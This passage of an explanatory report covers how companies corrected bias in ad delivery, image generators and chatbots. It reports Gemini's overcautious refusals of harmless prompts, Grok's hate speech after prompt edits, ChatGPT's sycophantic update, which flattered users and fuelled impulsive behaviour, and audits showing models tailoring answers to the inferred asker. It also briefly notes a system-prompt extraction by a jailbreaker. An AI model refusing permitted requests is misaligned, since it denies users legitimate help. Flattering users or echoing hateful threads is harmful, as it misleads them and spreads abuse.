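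Engineers can reduce both errors only by separating attacks from harmless posts better. If half of the attacks were in the top 0.3% of scores instead of the top 3.2%, removing those top-scoring posts would catch 1,500 attacks and take down 1,500 harmless posts instead of about 31,000. Tonneau and colleagues found that the main obstacle was posts that were rude or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. GPT-5.1, a language model from late 2025, caught most of the hate speech but also flagged a great many harmless tweets. Newer models may do better, but the human annotators agreed only moderately about what was hateful, which limits how well any model can match them.

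People can also review the posts that the classifier ranks highest, taking into account how many users are likely to see each one. In a simulation by Tonneau and colleagues, Twitter's reported number of moderators would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hate speech, averaged over six languages. Employing enough moderators to prevent 80% in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages studied would have cost 7.9%. These estimates assume that moderators work more slowly than they probably do, so the real cost might be lower.

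Around 2019, Facebook cut the time that reviewers spent on users' complaints about hate speech, according to documents described by Fox Business. This made it more dependent on software. Meta now plans to replace more human review with language models, which it says already outperform people in some policy areas. It credits them with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first half of 2026. It has not reported a similar improvement for hate speech.

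## Meta's advertising system: a fix with a legal target

Facebook's executives decided how far to correct the hate-speech software, but with housing ads they had to satisfy the US Justice Department. The department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in June 2022 for discriminating in how it delivered the ads. In the settlement, Meta agreed to measure the imbalance in who saw the ads, reduce it to fixed levels and let an outside firm check the results.

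### How a neutral ad reaches a skewed audience

An advertiser chooses which users are eligible to see an ad, such as all adults in one city, and sets a budget. Meta decides which of those users actually see it. Whenever someone reaches a space for an ad, the ads aimed at that person compete in an auction, and the one with the highest total value wins:

$$\text{total value} = \text{bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{quality score}$$

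The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely a user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Meta generally also sets the bid for each user, and the advertiser doesn't see any of these numbers.

An apartment ad might have a bid of $10 and a quality score of 0.05, while its best competitor has a total value of 0.20. If the model predicts a 2% chance that a woman will click, the ad's total value is 0.25 and it wins. If it predicts a 1% chance for a man, the total is 0.15 and the ad loses. When most women and men get predictions like these, even accurate ones, the ad reaches almost only women, although the advertiser wanted to reach both and some of the men would have clicked. As with Twitter's photo crops, always picking the top score turns a modest difference into a one-sided result.

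Budgets also affect who sees an ad. If other advertisers bid more for women than for men, women cost more to reach, and an ad with a small budget will go mostly to men.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed that Facebook's ad delivery was skewed. They ran paired ads to separate the effect of Facebook's system from that of the advertiser's targeting. An ad's content and budget each significantly affected who saw it, even when the targeting was highly inclusive. They traced the skew partly to the market for ads and partly to Facebook's predictions of which ads were relevant to whom.

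The effect can be large. For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues advertised a hair product associated with Black women to an audience that was about 43% Black. Black users received 60 to 65% of the impressions (individual showings of an ad). Few people would object to this skew for a hair product, but the Fair Housing Act prohibits discrimination in housing ads based on race, sex and five other characteristics.

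### What Meta agreed to in 2022

The US housing department opened the case with a complaint in August 2018. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the lawsuit that followed was the federal government's first over algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. The government objected to options that let advertisers include or exclude people by protected characteristics, to a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and to the ad delivery algorithm. Meta denied wrongdoing. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, so the settlement mattered mainly for the changes it required to the product.

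Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta had to stop using the lookalike tool for housing ads by the end of 2022 and show the department any new targeting option for such ads 30 days in advance. It also had to train several groups of staff in housing law, including the engineers who worked on ranking. The main requirement was that Meta build a new system to narrow the differences in sex and estimated race between the people eligible to see a housing ad and the people who saw it.

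The settlement did not at first say how narrow the gap had to be. Meta was to report its progress every month and propose targets based on its tests. If the two sides did not agree on targets by the end of the year, the settlement would lapse and the government could go back to court. They reached agreement on 9 January 2023, after a short extension. The deadline gave Meta a reason to build something that worked, but negotiating the targets meant that they reflected what its system could already do.

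Meta proposed the consulting firm Guidehouse as the outside reviewer and pays its fees, but the department had to approve the choice. Meta had to report every four months. If it missed a target, it had to explain why and what it would do about it. After two misses in a row, either side could start a dispute process that might end in court.

### Estimating race without asking

Meta could measure the balance between men and women from users' profiles, but it keeps no record of their race. Twitter's auditors had the same difficulty and compared counties instead of individuals. Meta uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, a method from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. It combines census statistics on surnames with statistics on where people live. For a person with surname $s$ in ZIP code $z$, the probability of belonging to racial group $r$ is

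$$P(r \mid s,z) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(z \mid r)}{\sum_{k} P(k \mid s)\,P(z \mid k)}$$

where the sum covers all the groups $k$. For example, say that 40% of the people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a ZIP code is home to 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white ones. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so someone with that name and address has a 67% chance of being Black. Meta assigns a person to a group when the probability exceeds 50%. It would therefore count everyone with this name and address as Black, and be wrong about a third of them.

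Such mistakes can hide part of the bias. If 30% of eligible white users see an ad and 10% of eligible Black users do, the gap is 20 percentage points. But if a quarter of the people in each estimated group belong to the other group, the measured rates are 25% and 15%, a gap of only 10 points.

Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) uses invented users to test the effect of raising the cut-off from 50% to 60%. The share of ads that met the looser of Meta's two standards for race rose from 78.6% to 80.5%, so the choice of cut-off made little difference. But the invented users had surnames and addresses but no true race to compare the estimates with, so the test couldn't measure how many people the method misclassifies.

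Meta also adds random noise to its counts, a technique called differential privacy, which makes it harder to work out one person's details from the totals. It tallies an ad's impressions by group in batches, adds a random amount to each batch's tally, and sums the results. Some of the noise cancels out as batches are added, so measurements are least reliable for ads with few impressions. Over $N$ batches, the typical error grows with $\sqrt{N}$ while the number of impressions grows with $N$, so the relative error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. If each batch has 100 impressions and a typical error of 10, the error is 10% after one batch and 1% after a hundred.

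Imana and colleagues question whether the noise is necessary, because anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can calculate the same estimate of race. Meta hasn't published the size of the batches or the amount of noise. An outsider who finds a discrepancy in Meta's figures can't tell whether it comes from the noise or from biased delivery.

### Correcting an ad while it runs

The new system, called the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who have seen an ad with the people who could have. For the second group it weights each eligible user by the number of ads of any kind that the user saw in the past 30 days, since someone who opens Facebook every hour has more chances to see any particular ad. If $E_g$ is group $g$'s share of those weighted eligible users and $D_g$ is its share of the ad's impressions so far, the variance is

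$$V = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g |E_g - D_g|$$

In the settlement, "variance" means the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. It is unrelated to variance in statistics.

Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience for the apartment ad, and of its first 1,000 impressions, 380 go to men and 620 to women. The variance is ½ × (|0.50 − 0.38| + |0.50 − 0.62|) = 0.12, or 12%. If 120 of those impressions had gone to men instead of women, the variance would have been zero.

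*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system then changes the ad's bids in later auctions. In each auction, one model addresses imbalance by sex and another addresses imbalance by race. Each receives the direction of the ad's current imbalance, such as "too few men", and a numerical summary of the user's activity that excludes sex and race. Training rewarded the models for raising bids that led to impressions for underserved groups and penalized them for raising bids that led to impressions for overserved ones. The models learned from this which patterns of activity tend to go with which group.

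Meta's correction depends on proxies, like the proxies for sex that Amazon's engineers could not keep out of their hiring tool. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if Meta's system succeeds, the effect is the same as if it had used people's sex and race directly.

The system raises the bid only if both models favour raising it. Otherwise, in the better of the two versions Meta tested, it lowers the bid. Increases use a fixed multiplier, which in past auctions would have lifted a housing ad to the top about 40% of the time. For the apartment ad, doubling the bid for a man raises the total value from 0.15 to 0.25, enough to win. If the next 1,000 impressions go to 540 men and 460 women, men will have received 920 of the 2,000 impressions, and the variance will have fallen from 12% to 4%.

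In Meta's two-week A/B test on real ads, the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% fell by 76% for sex and 54% for race. An earlier simulation had predicted larger drops, of 92% and 68%, because it didn't fully reproduce real auctions or the demands of running the system live. The version that only raised bids reduced the share less, by 54% for sex and 30% for race.

### The targets and the reviewer's figures

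The Justice Department (2023) told the court that the vast majority of housing ads on Meta's platforms had more than 1,000 impressions. The table shows the share of those ads that had to stay within each limit and the share that did so between May and August 2024.

| Limit on an ad's variance | Target for April 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result in mid-2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
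| Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target, including the slightly lower ones for all ads with at least 300 impressions. But for about one in seven of the larger ads, the racial makeup of the people who saw the ad differed by more than 10% from that of the eligible audience.

Guidehouse recalculated all the figures and matched Meta's results exactly. That confirms Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse worked from totals Meta supplied for each ad and had no data on individual users. To test the earlier steps, it created 10 million imaginary users and 10,000 imaginary ads and had Meta process them. It also recalculated the results counting every real ad with seriously incomplete or inconsistent data as a failure, and Meta still met all its targets. Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and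 received no information about what the correction cost advertisers.

Meta can also meet the targets in ways that help few people. If an ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, each sex gets half of the impressions and the variance is zero. Imana and colleagues give this example and recommend measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

The researchers also object that an ad with 1,000 impressions counts as much towards the targets as one with a million. The race target lets 19% of the larger ads exceed the 10% limit, and Meta may choose which ones. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, which the researchers used because Meta publishes data on them, the biggest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. Meta could therefore meet the target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers say the terms allow this, but give no evidence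 that Meta has done it.

### An independent test

Imana and colleagues also tested the system with real ads. They ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which switches the correction on, and once without the declaration. Meta may reject housing ads that lack the declaration, so the researchers used ads for other things, including golf, universities and insurance. Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours.

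Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, but North Carolina's public voter records include race. The researchers uploaded lists containing only Black voters from some parts of the state and only white voters from the others, so a viewer's location indicated their race. This meant the researchers didn't have to estimate race from surnames, as Meta's method does.

In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. In 15 of them it fell below 5%. The variance by sex needed less correction, because it was already below 5% for 15 of 18 ads.

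The researchers couldn't see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the audiences of the corrected ads. This probably makes the system look better than it is, because it assumes that the corrections work on average. But their estimate of 42% Black and 58% white is close to the 43% and 57% they measured separately among the Facebook accounts that matched their lists. The finding that the system reduces racial skew is therefore fairly secure.

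On average, making an ad's distribution fairer reduced the number of people it reached by 9.8% and raised the advertiser's cost of reaching 1,000 people by 12%. For the hair product, both groups being compared saw less of the ad in four of six tests. Critics call this levelling down, because the groups become more equal without either gaining. The tests were short, and the system took a few hours to start working, so the effects could be different in a longer campaign.

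Some of that cost seems avoidable. The researchers split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and compared them with a single corrected campaign. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in every group for the same money. Most advertisers couldn't do this because they don't know the race of their audience, but Meta could, using the estimates it already makes. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal numbers of impressions. The researchers present the method as evidence that cheaper corrections exist, not as a finished replacement.

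### What the target left out

The binding targets covered only housing ads shown in the United States, and only sex and estimated race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports that Meta later added age to the system. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the civil-rights group Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) objects that the system doesn't protect people from discrimination based on disability or national origin.

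Ebadolahi also points out that it ignores combinations of characteristics. An eligible audience might have equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. If an ad goes only to Black men and white women, in equal numbers, its variance is zero for both sex and race, even though no Black woman has seen it.

Meta voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, and planned to add insurance and other financial products in 2025. But Meta had no legal targets for these ads, and Imana and colleagues found that the correction was much weaker there. When they declared the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43 to 44% of its impressions went to Black users. When they declared the same ad as a job or credit ad, the share was 55 to 60%, compared with 60 to 65% without any correction. In every case the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing.

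The settlement was due to end on 27 June 2026, along with its targets, the reviewer's checks and the government's promise not to sue over the same allegations. As of November 2025, the Clearinghouse's copy of the court record showed no filings since January 2023, so neither side had asked the court for an extension. Neither appears to have announced since then whether Meta still applies the correction to housing ads. The Fair Housing Act still applies to Meta, but it sets no numerical limit on how far an ad's audience may differ from the people eligible to see it. The job and credit tests are the closest evidence of how Meta runs the system without such a limit, though they used one ad and three audiences.

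## Gemini's images and Grok's posts: corrections that overshot

Meta's correction for housing ads had a numerical limit and an outside reviewer. Google and xAI announced neither when they tried to correct their chatbots, Gemini and Grok, which compose something new for every user. Google wanted Gemini to draw a wider range of people, but it later drew America's Founding Fathers as Black. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wanted Grok to sound less left-wing, and it later praised Hitler. Outside researchers have also measured the tendencies that Google and Musk were reacting to.

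### What DALL-E 2 drew when the prompt left a gap

An image generator has to fill in whatever the user leaves out. If someone asks for a lawyer, the model gives the lawyer a sex, an age and a skin colour based on patterns in its training pictures. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI's own documentation for its image generator DALL-E 2 included pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of gender and racial bias.

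OpenAI accidentally made one such bias worse. Its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data. OpenAI set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many of these images as possible, and so discarded about 5% of the data, most of it harmless. To test the filters, it trained one version of an earlier model on the full data and another on the filtered data. Given the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version tended to generate images of men, and the filtered version generated almost only men.

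OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifiers might have biases of their own. The captions were consistent with this explanation, since filtering had cut the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by only 6%. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would still have made up 48% of the mentions afterwards. That shift is small compared with the one for chief executives, so either the filter removed a much larger share of some kinds of picture than of others, or the model exaggerated the change.

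OpenAI corrected for this by counting some of the remaining images more heavily. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Dogs are now a third of the collection, and counting each dog twice restores the balance. For real images, it trained another classifier to estimate the probability $q$ that an image came from the unfiltered data rather than the filtered data, and gave the image a weight of $q/(1-q)$. An image with $q = 0.8$ counted four times. With these weights, the changes in "woman" and "man" shrank to about 1%, and the model behaved much more like the unfiltered one.

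That only undid the filter's side effect. The unfiltered model had also drawn mostly male chief executives. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that making the filters less strict for the next version reduced the bias against generating women.

In July 2022 OpenAI also began to intervene after training. ForkLog's *OpenAI reduces bias and enhances safety in DALL-E 2* (2022) reports that OpenAI applied a new technique "at a systemic level" when a prompt described a person, such as a "firefighter", without naming a race or gender. A user later posted a rewritten DALL-E prompt on OpenAI's forum under the title *WOW, massive unwanted diversity injected into Dall-E API prompt*. In the rewritten farm scene, a Hispanic boy had a South Asian mother, a Black father and a white younger brother, a mix that would be plausible among strangers but is unlikely in one family.

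### Gemini in February 2024

Gemini began generating images of people at the start of February 2024, using a Google model called Imagen 2. Within three weeks, users had posted its pictures of Black Founding Fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"*. Gemini also often refused requests for pictures of white people, and conservative commentators accused Google of bias against them. Google then stopped Gemini from generating any images of people.

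Raghavan (2024), a senior vice-president at Google, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company wanted the feature to work for users all over the world. Someone who asks for football players may want people of several ethnicities, while someone who asks for a white vet, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that. Google's tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless prompts because it treated them as sensitive.

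Raghavan didn't say what the tuning consisted of. Google could have trained the model further, added words to users' prompts, or both. Many outsiders assumed that Gemini rewrote prompts. The user who posted about DALL-E on the forum had seen such claims about Gemini and thought them too blatant to be true until OpenAI's product did the same thing. That shows that OpenAI rewrote prompts, but not that Google did. If a rewriting rule had been the only cause, Google could have deleted it the same day, but it kept the feature off for six months. The delay may have been due to caution rather than technical difficulty.

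Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff in a memo that some of Gemini's responses had "shown bias" and were "completely unacceptable". He promised structural changes, new product guidelines, better launch processes, and more thorough tests and red-teaming. He hoped to relaunch within weeks. Images of people returned in August 2024 with a new model, Imagen 3, at first only for paying customers writing in English, according to Google's *New in Gemini*. Google said it had improved its sets of test prompts and run red-teaming exercises. It excluded photorealistic images of identifiable people and all images of minors, and published no figures on how often the original faults still occurred.

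### Grok in 2025

Grok replies publicly on X when users tag it in a post. xAI steers it partly through its system prompt, and two edits to that prompt had caused trouble before the summer. In February 2025, users found that Grok had instructions to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that an xAI engineer blamed an employee who "thought it would help" and said the company had reverted the change.

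On 14 May, at about 3:15 in the morning Pacific time, someone edited the prompt again, according to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025). Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes by talking about an alleged genocide of white South Africans, for which there is no evidence. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI said that the edit had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and had broken company policy. xAI didn't name the person responsible. Grok described an instruction to express this view even when the question was unrelated. That would fit what happened, but *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* points out that chatbots often invent such details.

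xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have a team watch for bad answers around the clock, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. These measures did not prevent a worse incident eight weeks later.

In June, Grok told a user that right-wing violence in America tended to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added lines to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praise for Hitler, some of them unprovoked. xAI suspended its replies that evening.

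According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), xAI traced the posts to a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which had added a set of outdated instructions to the prompt. The update was live for 16 hours. Staff removed instructions in a series of experiments to find which ones mattered, and identified three:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend "people who are politically correct".
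- It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
- It should reply like a human, keep the exchange engaging and not repeat information already in the post.

xAI said these lines had made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its "core values" and reinforce whatever leanings users had already expressed in a thread, including hate speech. This is a more specific explanation than Google gave, with the wording, the time and the duration. However, none of the three is the line about politically incorrect claims that xAI had added to the published prompt days earlier, so it remains unclear what that line contributed. Publishing the prompt had let journalists read the weekend's changes, but an update elsewhere in the code could still alter what Grok received.

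xAI removed the outdated code and went on adjusting the wording. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that it had taken the permission for politically incorrect statements out of Grok 3's prompt, while the prompt of the new Grok 4 allowed them if they were well supported. Grok 4 had faults of its own. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the July posts and repeated a Nazi nickname from them. When they asked what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. The programmer Simon Willison quotes xAI's statement about these faults, and Willison (2025) notes that the main remedy appeared to be one more line in the prompt, which told Grok to rely on independent analysis.

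New York Times reporters measured the effect of such edits by putting 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the different prompts that xAI had used. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that by 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. Grok still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version for businesses, without these prompts, answered about as neutrally as ChatGPT or Gemini. The set of questions was small, but the reporters recreated the old prompts, so the comparison is good evidence that the prompts caused much of the shift.

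### Why a general instruction overshoots

A general instruction applies in every context, including ones where it does harm. Suppose a chatbot gets a million requests a day for pictures of people, and a varied group suits 98% of them. An instruction to show a range of people is then wrong 20,000 times a day. If developers test it on 500 prompts like "a doctor" and "football players", they will find no errors, because they wrote the instruction for those cases. This invented example illustrates the mistake Raghavan described.

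Instructions also conflict, and their wording rarely makes clear which takes priority. Matching the tone of a conversation makes sense when replying to a joke, but in a thread full of extremists it contradicts the instruction to avoid hate speech. xAI also told Grok to write engaging replies, which favoured matching the tone over avoiding hate speech. Testing each instruction separately on ordinary posts could easily have missed this conflict.

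An instruction also doesn't specify how far to go. Meta's ad system stops favouring a group once that group is no longer short of impressions, but an instruction to show a range of people applies just as strongly when the model would have drawn a varied group anyway.

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured how much diversity prompts reduced the accuracy of historical images. They compiled 756 records of groups who took part in historical events, with the races or sexes involved. They asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, to draw these groups, first without and then with one of two general phrases about diversity in the prompt. They used a face classifier to identify which of seven racial groups appeared in each picture.

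| DALL-E 3, racial groups | Groups correctly shown or left out | Average surplus of groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With a general diversity phrase | 56.4–56.6% | 2.0–2.2 |
| With the phrase and facts from Wikipedia | 68.6–69.5% | 1.0 |

DALL-E 3 already drew too many groups without being asked, and the general phrases made this worse. When a language model first looked up who had been present and added those facts to the prompt, the pictures were more accurate than those from the plain prompts. Wan and colleagues couldn't test the Gemini feature because it was switched off at the time. Their result shows that a general instruction can cause errors like Gemini's and that adding facts to the prompt can prevent many of them, though this requires an extra search for each request.

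Correcting ordinary stereotypes also requires knowing which stereotype a prompt is likely to evoke. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried rewriting prompts and adjusting the model's internal representation of them. The best methods improved a combined score for bias and fidelity to the prompt by up to 9.5 points when the researchers supplied the stereotype, but by at most 2.9 points when the software had to find it in a database.

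*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) proposes an explicit target for each request. For "a doctor", a language model looks up the demographic make-up of doctors in a place the user chooses, and the system generates a set of pictures in those proportions. If it finds no reliable figures, it uses equal shares of six skin types. Someone still has to choose the target, but anyone can then compare the pictures with the stated target, which nobody outside Google could do with Gemini.

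### What image generators draw now

The stereotypes that Google set out to correct are still common. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, used four generations of Stable Diffusion to make 8,000 pictures of people in 20 occupations. The share of men was 77.0% in the oldest generation and 77.3%, 81.0% and 70.1% in the next three. Women hold 48% of American jobs in science but made up only 1 to 18% of the pictured scientists. Men appeared in 57.6% of the pictures even for occupations done mostly by women.

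How biased a model appears depends on the standard used. Between 94% and 100% of the firefighters depicted were men. That is close to the share in the actual workforce, which is 8% female, but it is nearly the worst possible result on the researchers' stereotype score, which measures distance from an even split.

Commercial models also have strong defaults, but not always in the same direction. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) gave two of them four prompts that mention only a person, 400 times each. The table shows the share of pictures that a face classifier judged to be of men.

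| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Google) |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

Balestrio suggests that Google may have overcorrected for an earlier excess of men, but has no evidence about how either company trained its model. The pictures showed no such correction for race. The classifier labelled about 96% of the people in both sets as white, and no one in Google's 1,600 pictures as Black. Google's pictures did cover a wider range of skin tones than OpenAI's, so the racial labels may make them look more uniform than they were.

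Other tests of Google's models found bias in the same direction. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) compared generated images with US census data and found that Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people by 20% in images for occupational prompts. The model underrepresented Black people wherever they made up more than 5% of the real population for a prompt.

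Bias also varies with the kind of picture. *Generative AI May Reinforce Social Biases in Software Engineering Education* (2026) found that GPT Image 2 and Imagen 4 usually drew software teams with varied skin tones, and that their groups were more balanced between men and women than their pictures of one engineer. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) found more bias in storyboards and comics than in single photos, and more in Korean than in English. A company that tests only English prompts for single photos would miss much of this bias.

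Users can't always correct an image model's default by asking. Dai and colleagues wrote three prompts for each of 1,831 scenes: one neutral, one naming the stereotypical attribute and one naming its opposite. They chose scenes where the open model Qwen-Image leaned towards a stereotype, so the results don't show how common stereotypes are overall. In scenes where every picture from the neutral prompt showed the stereotype, Qwen-Image followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. For example, it drew a man for "a mover helping with relocation" and still drew men when the researchers asked for a woman mover.

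The excessive caution that Raghavan described may not have gone away either. Google's Nano Banana 2 returned no picture for 21.2% of the neutral prompts, mostly in the race, religion and profession categories. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 returned no picture for only 0.3%, but its pictures scored slightly higher for stereotypes, at 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.2 for Nano Banana 2.

### Measuring political slant

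Musk's complaint that chatbots lean left also has support. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Many of the models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, which more users trusted. A request for neutrality is still a general instruction, but it doesn't push the model towards the right.

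The companies have built their own tests for political bias. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles each. A second model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting opinions as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Answers to neutral questions showed little bias, while emotionally charged left-wing questions produced more of it than charged right-wing ones.

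OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, which keeps that figure low. If one response in 1,000 were political, up to 10% of political responses could be biased and the estimate would still hold.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one for an essay defending Democratic health policy and one for an essay defending Republican health policy, to check whether a model helps equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, but it agreed with GPT-5 as a grader on 92% of cases, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without their system prompts, which it says can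 appreciably change the results.

Grok scored high on Anthropic's test when run with its system prompt. This doesn't contradict the New York Times's reporting, because a chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides and still give a slanted answer to a direct question. Anthropic's test also measures single responses to short requests, so it wouldn't show what Grok might post in a long thread of extremist comments.

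Direct questions have their own weakness, because the answers depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three standard sets of political questions. By default, all six leaned left. On the 500 survey questions that most divide American voters, their answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' in 70 to 77% of cases. That share fell to between 14 and 43% when the researchers began the prompt by saying that a conservative Republican was asking, and rose only to between 85 and 93% when they said a progressive Democrat was.

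The researchers argue that the models assume by default that the questioner is an academic or a pollster who expects left-leaning answers. When asked what the person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence. But the models that leaned furthest left by default also moved furthest right for a conservative questioner, which is hard to explain if each had a fixed ideology.

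A company that corrected the default score could therefore overshoot for some of its users. On a scale from −2 (left) to 2 (right), GPT-5 scored about −1.07 by default and 0.47 when a conservative was asking. If engineers moved every answer 1.07 points to the right, GPT-5 would score 0, or perfectly balanced, on the standard questionnaire, but its answers to conservatives would score 1.54.

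## ChatGPT's flattering update of April 2025

The chatbots that gave conservatives more conservative answers in Törnberg and Schimmel's tests were showing a form of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's good. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days, although some of its testers had felt before the release that something was wrong. OpenAI published a detailed post-mortem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, adds accounts from more than 40 current and former employees.

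### From release to rollback

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Engineers built many candidate versions with slightly different training recipes, then ran A/B tests on a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations. Four employees told the Times that users in these tests preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

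OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

Users began complaining right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. When another asked if they were one of the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live, ChatGPT answered that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize", according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. The post-mortem mentions worse behaviour than flattery, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act on impulse.

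By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm while they prepared the rollback. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompt from before and after the change. Fortune (2025) reports that the earlier version told the model to adapt to the user's tone and "match the user's vibe". xAI had a similar instruction in Grok's prompt when Grok praised Hitler that July.

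The rollback started on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday afternoon Altman wrote that all free users had the old version again and that paying users would hopefully get it later that day, according to Fortune.

The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was also too flattering. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI could have gone back further, but it didn't want to lose GG's improvements over its predecessors in maths, science and coding. A rollback replaces the whole model, so engineers can't use one to restore an earlier personality and keep those improvements.

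### How several good changes added up to a bad one

OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately and then combines them in one model. Its reward signals include correctness, safety, whether users like the answer, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The balance between these signals shapes the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including ones to how OpenAI used user feedback, to ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and to the freshness of its data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. In its post-mortem, OpenAI said its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

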